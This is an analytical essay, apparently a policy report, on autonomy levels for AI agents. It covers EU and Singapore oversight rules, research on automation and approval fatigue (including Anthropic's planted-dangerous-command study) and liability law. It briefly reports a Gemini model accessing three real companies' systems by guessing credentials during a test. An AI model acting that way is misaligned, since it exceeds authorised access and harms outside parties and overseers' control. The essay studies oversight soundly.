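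No study seems to have tested whether independent raters agree when they apply Feng and colleagues' five levels. Staufer and colleagues applied the levels to 30 products, and a second person reviewed every entry in their index. They found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 entries, but this count covers all 45 fields, most of which have nothing to do with autonomy. A reviewer who has seen the first answer is also more likely to accept it than someone starting afresh. Some entries, such as Claude Code's range of level 1 to level 4, are so broad that they leave little to disagree about.

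Wu and colleagues first used the five user roles in their survey, but people in the pilot found the options difficult and slow to interpret. The researchers replaced them with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. This is weak evidence that the roles are hard to apply, because only three people took part in the think-aloud sessions, and they were choosing a level for their own work without training. Professional inspectors might find the roles easier to use.

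Other scales also lack evidence that different raters would give the same scores. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores agents on seven dimensions, both during a task and when nobody has given them anything to do. Its instructions are meant for independent raters, but one person scored all six systems and had developed the one that scored highest. Presgraves discloses this, and the scale may be sound, but one person's scores can't show whether a second rater would agree.

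### An experiment that could settle it

In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) claim to have evidence that an agent's autonomy is independent of its capability. They scored autonomy on delegation, consultation and collaboration with the user, and tested the score in a simulated supply chain where each company orders stock from the next. Their evidence is that autonomy was only weakly linked to a company's costs.

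That conclusion goes too far. Higher autonomy helped companies near the start of the chain and harmed those near the customer, and such opposite effects can average out to a weak overall relationship. Costs also result from an agent's skill and freedom together, so they can't show whether one depends on the other.

A better experiment would vary the two separately. Researchers could combine three models of different strength with three sets of controls, for example one that asks before every action, one that asks before deployment and one that never asks. That gives nine agents. Each would attempt the same tasks with standby users of similar skill, assigned at random, and raters who didn't know which model they were seeing would assign the levels. The possible results are easy to tell apart:

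| What the test measures | Better model, same controls | Stricter controls, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Need for help | The level rises | The level stays the same |
| The design decision | The level stays the same | The level falls |
| The lower of the two | The level rises only if the agent couldn't manage what its controls allowed | The level falls only if the controls are now stricter than the agent needs |

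If the level changed with the controls but not with the model, assisted evaluation would measure autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it. If the level changed with the model, assisted evaluation would be another capability test. The outcome in the bottom row seems most likely when testers leave the approval prompts on, and the outcome in the top row when they switch them off.

A company with many users could run a similar experiment on real work. It could give new users the same model, randomly assign them different default approval settings, and compare how often they approved, interrupted and corrected the agent over several months. It could then keep the defaults fixed and randomly assign two models. Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 was a partial version of the first experiment, but it was not randomized, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain a difference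 in users' behavior.

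## Oversight: what the rules require and what people manage

Regulators have acted without a reliable test of autonomy. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in certain uses and puts further duties on companies that make especially capable models. Singapore advises organisations to limit what an agent can do and to choose the points at which a person must approve its actions. Neither has adopted a scale of autonomy levels. If they did, a company could ask for lighter rules because its agent works at an "approver" level, where a person must approve any serious action. Whether regulators should agree depends on how often that person would reject a bad action.

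### The EU starts from the use

The AI Act's oversight duty applies only to high-risk systems. Most of these are used in listed areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democracy. AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

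Repairing billing software is not on the list, so the duty probably wouldn't cover the billing agent in either setting, even though it changes a live system overnight with nobody watching. The duty would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, even if a recruiter reads every application and makes every decision. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they don't materially influence decisions, for example because they only do preparatory work, but not systems that profile people. This exemption is the closest the Act comes to relaxing the duty because of the human's role, and it depends on how much the system affects the decision, regardless of who signs off on it.

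Article 14 sets out the duty itself. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
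- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The Act requires oversight of all high-risk systems, and that oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Autonomy therefore affects only how much oversight a system needs. The Act has no scale of autonomy, so providers have to judge what a given level requires.

These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, which an amendment postponed from 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system started on schedule in August 2026. According to AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, it doesn't cover an agent that communicates only with other machines. The duty would apply if the billing agent emailed customers about their refunds, but not if it only repaired code.

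The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of AI systems and models already cover agents, but describes this view as preliminary.

A rule based on use is awkward to apply to general agents, because people can use them for almost any computer-based work. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, as not strictly binding but likely to influence regulators. According to the commentator p4sc4l, a provider could not avoid the high-risk duties under this draft by writing "not for high-risk use" in its terms while marketing the product for hiring or legal work. The provider would still have to work out which uses its marketing encourages.

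### Compute as a stand-in for capability

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which usually form the core of an agent. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that could cause harm on a very large scale. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators presume if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

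A common rule of thumb estimates that number by multiplying the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^24

This model is just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens instead would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations and put it over, though it might be only slightly more capable.

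A developer can calculate this figure before training ends, without running any tests. But the figure becomes less informative as better methods produce the same capability with less computation, so the Act directs the Commission to update the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that a company over the threshold can also try to show from its model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk.

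The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, and its guidance on agents lists the model's "level of autonomy" among the factors that can decide the designation. Article 14 uses the same phrase, but it can hardly mean the same thing there. A model that nobody has yet built into a product has no user and no approval settings, so its autonomy has to be something like what it could do alone, and the annex that governs designation does list autonomy under evaluations of the model's capabilities. EU law therefore already treats autonomy as a capability when it regulates models, but uses the word more loosely for high-risk systems, where it could include the human's role.

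Recent incidents show why regulators also need rules that don't depend on a user. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials that it treated as allowed in the test. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts are questioning how far the EU's powers extend as such cases accumulate, while the EU maintains that regulators have the tools they need. Article 14 would help little here because it covers oversight of high-risk systems in use, and Google was testing this model itself. An autonomy level based on the customer's role would help no more. The duties for systemic-risk models at least require developers to consider a model's autonomous capabilities when they manage its risks.

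### Singapore starts from the action

Singapore's IMDA published its framework for AI agents in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added case studies on problems such as automation bias and agents from outside suppliers.

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the framework's four parts. First, organisations should choose suitable uses for agents and limit the agents' autonomy, tools and data beforehand. Second, they should make people "meaningfully accountable" by defining significant checkpoints that require human approval. Third, they should test agents and control which services the agents can reach. Fourth, they should give users the information and training to use agents responsibly.

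The company might first remove the billing agent's access to the customer database, which it doesn't need to repair the retry routine. It might then require approval only for deployment. This resembles a role-based level, but the approval applies to one action, so the company doesn't have to choose a single level for the agent.

IMDA also expects human approvals to become less reliable as people get used to a system. Its announcement defines automation bias as over-trusting a system that has performed reliably in the past, and warns that more capable and autonomous agents may make it worse. Mondaq's guide to the framework lists checkpoints, regular audits and real-time monitoring as ways to adapt the human's role to this problem. It also mentions explicitly dividing responsibility among decision-makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and using contracts to do the same with suppliers.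 A company that follows this advice will know who is responsible for approving a deployment, but that person may still do it poorly.

### What role-based levels would add

Levels could be most useful where a law requires oversight but leaves its form open. The table compares Article 14's requirements with two of the roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, using the example of an agent that ranks job applicants and sends interview invitations.

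| What the recruiter must be able to do | As approver (level 4) | As observer (level 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the agent and notice problems | Depends on what the approval screen shows | Depends on what the activity log shows |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Depends on training and workload | Depends on training and workload |
| Interpret the ranking | Depends on the reasons the agent gives | Depends on the reasons in the log |
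| Disregard, override or reverse the result | Can refuse a list before invitations go out | Can only switch the agent off |
| Halt the agent in a safe state | Only if the developer adds a way to do it | Has an off switch, but half the invitations may already be out |

The level fully determines the answer in only one of the five rows. Still, it suggests that a strict level 5 agent, which the user can stop but not correct, would have trouble complying in a high-risk use. Safin and Balta's version of level 5, in which a person can intervene, would come closer to complying. A provider that had to declare a level would also have to explain who can override the agent, and a regulator could check that control.

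But levels are a poor way to decide which agents need oversight at all. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (16 November 2026), the EU's scientific and ethics advisers recommended stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. If high autonomy alone is enough, even the small language model that restarts the billing server needs stronger oversight. Requiring both autonomy and a serious possible harm would avoid this and fit the advisers' view that lower-risk uses can develop faster.

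For most of the roles in the table, only evidence about people can show whether the role works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to test compliance with Article 14, ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. An inspector with a checklist could confirm in minutes that the recruiter has an "approve" button, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the recruiter notices a bad ranking.

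### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) set out the main difficulty with supervising automation. She was writing mostly about industrial plants in which a computer controls the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, yet they leave people the jobs that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Canellas and Haga later made a similar complaint about cars.

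Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments. After months of watching a computer do it, the same operator may overshoot, and then can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Knowledge of how to diagnose faults also fades, and classroom teaching is a weak substitute because people build that knowledge by trying things and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire.

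The billing company faces the same problem over a longer period. Its engineer has spent years tracing such faults by hand and can therefore judge the agent's diagnosis. A colleague who joins next year and only approves repairs may never learn to tell a good diagnosis from a merely plausible one.

Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately has no such preparation, and neither does an engineer woken by the billing agent at two in the morning.

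Watching for rare faults is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect the faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

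Bainbridge writes that when a computer is used because it makes better decisions than people, the operator who has to check those decisions has "an impossible task". The operator can't follow all the computer's reasoning as it happens, and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that if people need to check the details, the computer must use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. A coding agent that worked this way would lose some of the speed that made it attractive.

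Unlike an aircraft or a chemical reactor, software can often wait. The billing agent can hold its new code until someone has read it, although customers keep paying twice in the meantime. Bainbridge also thought that a process should shut down automatically when this is simple and cheap. Waiting gives the engineer time to think, but they may still miss the mistake.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Her final irony was that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to intervene. If so, a regulator that relaxed its training requirements as agents became more reliable would be reducing training when operators needed more of it.

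### What happens when the automation fails

Bainbridge argued mainly from industrial experience and research on skill and attention. By 2014 there were enough experiments to test part of the argument. Wickens, Linda Onnasch and two other colleagues pooled 18 studies that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each study from less to more automated, then checked whether people's results rose or fell as automation increased.

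Their measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a result always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no overall trend. With three degrees of automation, for example, there are three pairs to compare. If the result rises in two pairs and falls in one, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

| What the experiments measured | Number of studies | Average tau | As automation increased |
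|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Better results |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 | Worse results |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 | Somewhat less work |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Somewhat poorer awareness |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. The studies disagreed a lot about workload and awareness, which is not visible in the averages. Six studies found that more automation reduced workload, four found no difference and two found an increase. For awareness, five found a loss, four no difference and two an improvement. The results for performance were clearer and support Wickens's prediction about failures.

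The trade-off was much sharper in the six experiments where the automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing an action for them. The average tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 after a failure. This is the most useful finding for role-based levels because it suggests where the harm begins. Only some of the six experiments measured what happened after a failure, so the second figure depends on very few studies. But it makes sense that people who have been choosing actions themselves are readier to take over.

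An approver is on the risky side of this line because the agent has already chosen the action. The billing company could reduce the risk by having the agent explain the double charges, describe two workable remedies and let the engineer choose. The engineer would then be closer to what Feng and colleagues call a consultant. Choosing would take longer than clicking "yes", but the engineer would have to think about why one remedy is better.

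These experiments test approvers only indirectly. Their participants had to do a task by hand after the automation broke down, whereas an approver has to spot a bad proposal from automation that appears to be working. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the selection of studies was reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex systems, whose behaviour they consider essentially unpredictable.

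### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic has since run an experiment on approvers, which it published in August 2026 when it made auto mode the default for Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about whether they would approve a dangerous command.

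Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published counts also show how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
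| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier also let through 116 harmful commands, and testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. People therefore did worse on the commands where a company might rely on them to catch what the software missed. Six is a small number, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands the classifier allowed may also have looked more innocent to people.

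Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their answers.

With over a thousand testers, the 13.6% is accurate to within about two percentage points for this setting. It is less certain whether the figure applies elsewhere. These people weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. An engineer looking after a live billing system would probably be more careful. But people are usually more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, and these testers still approved the command six times out of seven.

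Anthropic has an interest in the result. It published the study to support a change to its own product, and it reports in the same announcement that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. Software that blocked every command would score 100% but be useless, so the 89% means little without the rate at which the classifier blocks safe commands. The nearest evidence comes from one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

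Anthropic also compared real sessions and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may prefer manual approval.

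The 97% approval rate for permission prompts in the company's usage data doesn't show whether people catch unsafe commands, because nearly all of the commands may have been safe. The experiment tests this by planting a command that people should not approve. The independent developer Simon Willison wants outside confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks, but he accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that constant approvals won't keep people safe.

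The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users don't approve everything by reflex. Users see a plan before the work starts, and it concerns what they want, which they know better than the agent does. But a user can reject a plan because it is too ambitious or unappealing, so the rate doesn't show that people notice dangerous plans. Testing that would require repeating the experiment with a dangerous step in a plan.

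Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The billing agent's deployment is one such change. The advice is compatible with the experiment if the engineer reviews one deployment carefully, but much less so if it is the last of forty prompts.

### Agents that wear out their overseers

Approval prompts may also make people worse at approving. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using AI systems for long periods weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They also argue that current agents make control hard to keep even when people officially have it. A year earlier, two of them had argued that nobody should build fully autonomous agents because people must keep some control.

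They criticize role-based schemes for defining the user's role without considering how much thinking it demands. Suppose the billing agent asks, in its thirty-eighth prompt, to run a database command. To judge the request, the engineer has to remember that the agent changed the retry limit at the twelfth prompt, understand what the agent is now trying to do, and foresee how the command could affect customers. The engineer also wants the repair finished. The term "approver" covers both an engineer who thinks all this through and one who clicks "yes" because they want to go home.

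The longer-term argument, which builds on Bainbridge, is that people who delegate more get less practice, and people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the knowledge to check its work. Mitchell and colleagues add that training creates a feedback loop, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. When a tired overseer approves a confident summary without checking it, the developer counts this as a success. The next version then learns to write summaries that get quick approval, which makes careful checking even less likely.

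The evidence is uneven. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that describes the feedback loop as a potential one. Some of its evidence comes from studies of quite different activities, such as an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. Anthropic's experiment fits the paper's account of fatigue within a session but provides no evidence about skills over months or years. The loss of practice is easier to believe, given what industry already knew in 1983.

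Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often, which may be a form of adaptation.

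Their remedies fall into six groups: friction, decision design, monitoring of the overseer, training, scheduling and role design. The billing company could adopt several of them easily. It could ask the engineer to write down a likely cause before seeing the agent's diagnosis, so that the agent's answer doesn't shape the engineer's. It could replace the forty prompts with a few reviews of completed pieces of work, and let software check anything that doesn't need judgement. Before deployment, the agent could prompt the engineer to state what assumption the approval depends on. The engineer could also repair some faults without the agent, as Bainbridge's operators would control the plant by hand.

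Organisational changes are likely to cost more. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and sharing long jobs among several people. They also recommend that employers stop rewarding output in ways that discourage scrutiny, and that the person who approves an action shouldn't be the one who benefits from it. The billing engineer does benefit, because approving the fix ends the working day.

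Monitoring is the remedy most relevant to regulators. A company can track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the overseer catches. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people will adapt to whatever the company measures. If managers reward longer reviews, engineers can wait before clicking. Bainbridge worried that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would teach operators not to trust it. Telling overseers about each planted error right after their decision should reduce that problem, though it also reminds them that tests happen.

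Users may resist these measures, since early evidence suggests that they dislike designs that make them rely less on AI. Better screens are also not enough to ensure effective oversight. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a fieldwork study of how scientists in a computational biology laboratory oversee agents, distinguishes auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. According to the Internet Society's *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents*, approval prompts and pause buttons work only if users can recognise a mistake and intervene before its effects spread. An "approver" level guarantees users the chance to intervene, but does not ensure that they will recognise a mistake.

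### What an approval is worth

The protection an approver provides depends on the share of bad actions that the person catches. If p is the chance that the agent proposes a bad action and c is the share of bad actions that the approver refuses, the chance that a bad action goes ahead is:

p × (1 − c)

If the billing agent would get 20 in every 1,000 deployments badly wrong, an engineer who caught 13.6% of the bad ones would let about 17 through. One who caught 5% would let through 19, and one who caught 90% would let through two. These figures are illustrations, because a bad deployment may be easier or harder to recognise than the commands in Anthropic's study. The agent is at level 4 in all three cases, so a regulator can't tell from the level whether the engineer's approval removes most of the risk or almost none.

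Adding another approver helps less than it might seem. The AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. If each caught 13.6% of errors independently, together they would catch about 25%. They would probably catch fewer, because people tend to miss the same errors and each may rely on the other to be careful.

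An "approver" level therefore doesn't justify lighter rules by itself. It could for a particular action if the company shows that its approvers catch most errors under realistic working conditions. The company would have to limit approvals to a few consequential decisions and give people the time and information to make them. It could then test the approvers with planted errors and publish the result. If the billing company's engineers caught 54 of 60 planted faults, a regulator could be fairly confident that they catch at least about 80% of faults of that kind. The regulator might then let the company skip, for example, a separate outside review of each deployment. The company would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the approval screen, and periodically even without such changes, because engineers' skills can fade.

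Even a good result should not loosen the rules based on capability, because a criminal who takes over the agent won't wait for approval. It also should not replace limits on access. Willison responds to the remaining risks by looking for ways to run agents without data or tools that could cause harm. If the billing agent has no way to issue refunds, a tired engineer can't approve one by mistake.

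## Liability: who answers for what the agent did

Suppose the billing company leaves its agent with access to the customer database, and the agent deletes 8,000 records that it mistook for duplicates. A role-based level might help a court decide who should bear the cost, because it records who was supposed to be in control.

Much of the relevant law is tort law, which lets people claim compensation from someone they have no contract with. Under negligence, people are liable for foreseeable harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defect in its product, often even if the manufacturer was careful. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for what another does on its behalf, as an employer does for an employee. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) reports that scholars increasingly doubt whether rules designed for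 human agency and predictable causes suit AI agents.

### Liability that follows control

In the 2024 workshop paper *Levels of Autonomy*, Smakman, Soder and colleagues proposed a scale of autonomy to guide such decisions. Three of them expanded the idea in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface.

The brief argues that liability should follow control. It sorts agents into five levels by the range of their functions, who decides when and how they act, and how much of the outside world they can reach. At the lowest levels, an agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and its user is mostly liable. At level 5, it acts with little human intervention, and more of the liability moves to its developers, meaning everyone who built the model, the scaffold or another part of the product. The brief would often hold them jointly responsible,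 so that a victim doesn't have to find out which of them made the mistake.

This fits negligence law fairly well. Whether someone took reasonable care depends on what they could have done, so a court has to know which controls each party had. A higher standard of care for level 5 agents would also give developers a reason to add approvals, activity logs and emergency stops. Interface thinks legislators could also use the levels to decide when to impose strict liability, which applies even to people who took every reasonable precaution. It considers agents at levels 1 to 3 unlikely to be dangerous enough to justify it, but thinks level 5 agents might be.

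The brief is inconsistent about liability at level 3, where a company would most need clarity. According to its summary, liability starts moving to developers at level 3, but a later passage leaves it with the user at level 3 and starts the move at level 4. The brief gives approval of financial transactions as an example of a control for an agent at level 3 or 4, so a company whose engineer approves each deployment can't tell whether liability has started to move to the developer.

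The criteria can also give different levels for the same agent. The script that restarts the billing server has one narrow function, which suggests a low level, but it decides when to act, which suggests a high one. If it restarts the server during a payment run, the level doesn't settle whether the company or the script's author should pay.

Interface identifies a more serious problem. If less control always meant less liability, the billing company could protect itself by switching off approvals and letting its agent run unsupervised. The brief therefore proposes that users stay responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it. That is sensible, but a court would then have to examine how careful the company was whatever the agent's level of autonomy, so knowing the level would save the court little work.

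### What British law excuses

The model for the proposal is British law on self-driving cars, chiefly the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act divides a driver's responsibilities among new legal roles:

| Role | Answers for | Doesn't answer for |
|---|---|---|
| User-in-charge: a person in the car who could take the controls but isn't driving | Insurance, loads, tolls and where they leave the car; setting off in an obviously dangerous vehicle | Offences that arise from how the car drives itself, such as speeding |
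| Authorised self-driving entity: normally the manufacturer or developer | Keeping the car up to the legal standard for self-driving; traffic infractions the car commits | An infraction that was wholly the operator's fault |
| Licensed operator: an organisation overseeing a car that has no user-in-charge | Detecting problems during the journey and responding to them | Offences that arise from how the car drives itself |

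If a car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence. The government can instead order the authorised entity to prevent similar infractions, fine it, or make it compensate other road users. A car with nobody in a position to drive must have a licensed operator. Anyone who uses such a car on a public road without that oversight commits a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

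The user-in-charge may have to take over, for example when a car driving itself on a motorway meets roadworks it can't handle. The car issues a "transition demand", which gives the person a set time to take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally until that time runs out. The person's immunity then ends under section 48 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, even if they haven't taken control. But the car must also deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. If it fails to do so in a way that breaks the conditions of its authorisation, the person keeps the immunity for what the car does.

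Someone who takes over also has some protection. If the car was speeding when it handed over control, the new driver isn't guilty of speeding, provided they slow down as a careful and competent driver would.

These immunities concern criminal offences, and a separate Act of 2018 covers compensation. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) explains that the victim of a crash caused by a car that was driving itself doesn't need to prove that anyone was at fault, because the insurer pays directly. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or whoever else was responsible, but the victim doesn't have to wait while companies argue about who was in control.

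### Why British law has no levels

The 2024 Act has a single test, and the two Law Commissions whose report led to it decided against tying that test to the SAE levels. Interface's brief is therefore wrong to describe both Acts as classifying by levels of autonomy, and correcting this removes much of the precedent for the brief's own levels.

Under section 1, a vehicle passes if its maker intended a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and no one is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which the government must set with the aim of matching or exceeding the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The result can depend on location, so a car may count as self-driving on a motorway but not in a town.

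The part about monitoring describes a human role, while the part about safety describes a capability. A maker can't excuse its customers from watching the road just by saying so in the manual, because the government must first be satisfied that the car drives well enough.

The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission give several reasons in their full report for leaving out the SAE levels. The levels describe what a designer intends, while a regulator has to verify what a car does. People also disagreed widely, even within the field, about what each level covered. And the boundary between levels 3 and 4 is blurred. A level 4 car must be able to reach a stable stop by itself, but stopping in its own lane can count, and some level 3 cars can do that too.

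The strongest reason the commissions give is that a person either pays attention or doesn't, even though driver assistance technology shades gradually into self-driving. Like Bainbridge, they cite research on how hard passive monitoring is. People who are legally allowed to stop watching can't fairly be blamed for missing something, so the law needs one clear line between having to watch and not having to. Several levels with gradually changing duties would make that line harder to see.

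The commissions applied this reasoning to burst tyres, which SAE International expects the person in a level 3 car to deal with unprompted. They thought this was too much to expect of someone who had been doing something else, since even attentive drivers often panic and brake. Under their recommendations, the person has to respond only to a clear transition demand that leaves enough time to understand the situation. They found no agreed figure for how long that is, though an international regulation on lane-keeping systems sets a minimum of ten seconds.

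### A model that nobody has tried

The immunity is not yet in force. Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which contains the self-driving test and the rules for authorised entities and operators, is marked "prospective" on the official legislation website. The provisions in force are narrower. Since 1 January 2026, an existing offence of tampering with vehicles has covered self-driving equipment and software (Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*). A permit scheme for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May (Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*).

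Companies have been slow to use even that. London's first robotaxi service, which Wayve runs with Uber, licensed its cars as private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the permit route for driverless services was still unused in September 2026. It is therefore unknown whether the immunity protects users fairly and makes manufacturers more careful.

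AI agents also lack the institutions that would make such an immunity safe. No public body has certified that the billing agent can work unsupervised, no licensed operator watches it overnight, and no compulsory insurance pays the people it harms. Interface acknowledges the missing authorisation and concludes that users should take more care in choosing an agent, but the lack of these institutions weakens the comparison a good deal. In Britain, the person in the car can stop watching because specific organisations have accepted duties for the car, whereas nobody has accepted such duties for the billing agent when its engineer goes home.

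### The driver who was supposed to be watching

An American jury had to decide how much responsibility a human supervisor bore for a crash. On an evening in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot was a level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

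If liability depended only on the assigned role, McGee would have carried all of it. Tesla argued that he was solely to blame and noted that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* replied that the company let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to check that drivers were watching, and marketed the feature in a way that encouraged them to trust it. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

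In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found that the car had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The compensation for the victims came to $129 million, so Tesla's share was:

0.33 × $129 million = about $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the company's total to about $243 million. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

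The driver's role still mattered, since the jury gave him two-thirds of the blame. But the role was evidence about his own carelessness and didn't protect the company that had assigned it. A manufacturer that tells people to supervise can foresee that some won't, and a jury may ask what the manufacturer did about that.

One verdict doesn't bind other courts, and two California juries had found for Tesla in 2023 in cases about Autopilot. A better warning or a more reckless driver might produce a different split. (British law will address part of the plaintiffs' complaint before anyone crashes. From 7 January 2027, regulations will restrict how companies market automated vehicles, as described in Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.)

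The argument easily extends to an agent that asks for approval. Its developer may insist that the customer's engineer was responsible for reading every prompt. But after Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an engineer clicking "yes" without noticing the danger.

### No blaming the agent

A company might also argue that its agent acted by itself, so no person was at fault. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares, the airline similarly suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

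California has put the same answer into a statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to prove a case, and defendants can dispute whether the AI caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it. They can also present evidence that someone else was partly at fault. A developer sued over the deleted records could point out that the company's engineer approved the deletion, and the company could reply that the prompt didn't show what the command would delete.

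The human's role is still useful for dividing blame among people and companies, but none of the blame can go to the agent. In California, calling an agent "level 5" gives neither its developer nor its user an excuse, because the label only means that the agent acted alone.

### A product with a defect

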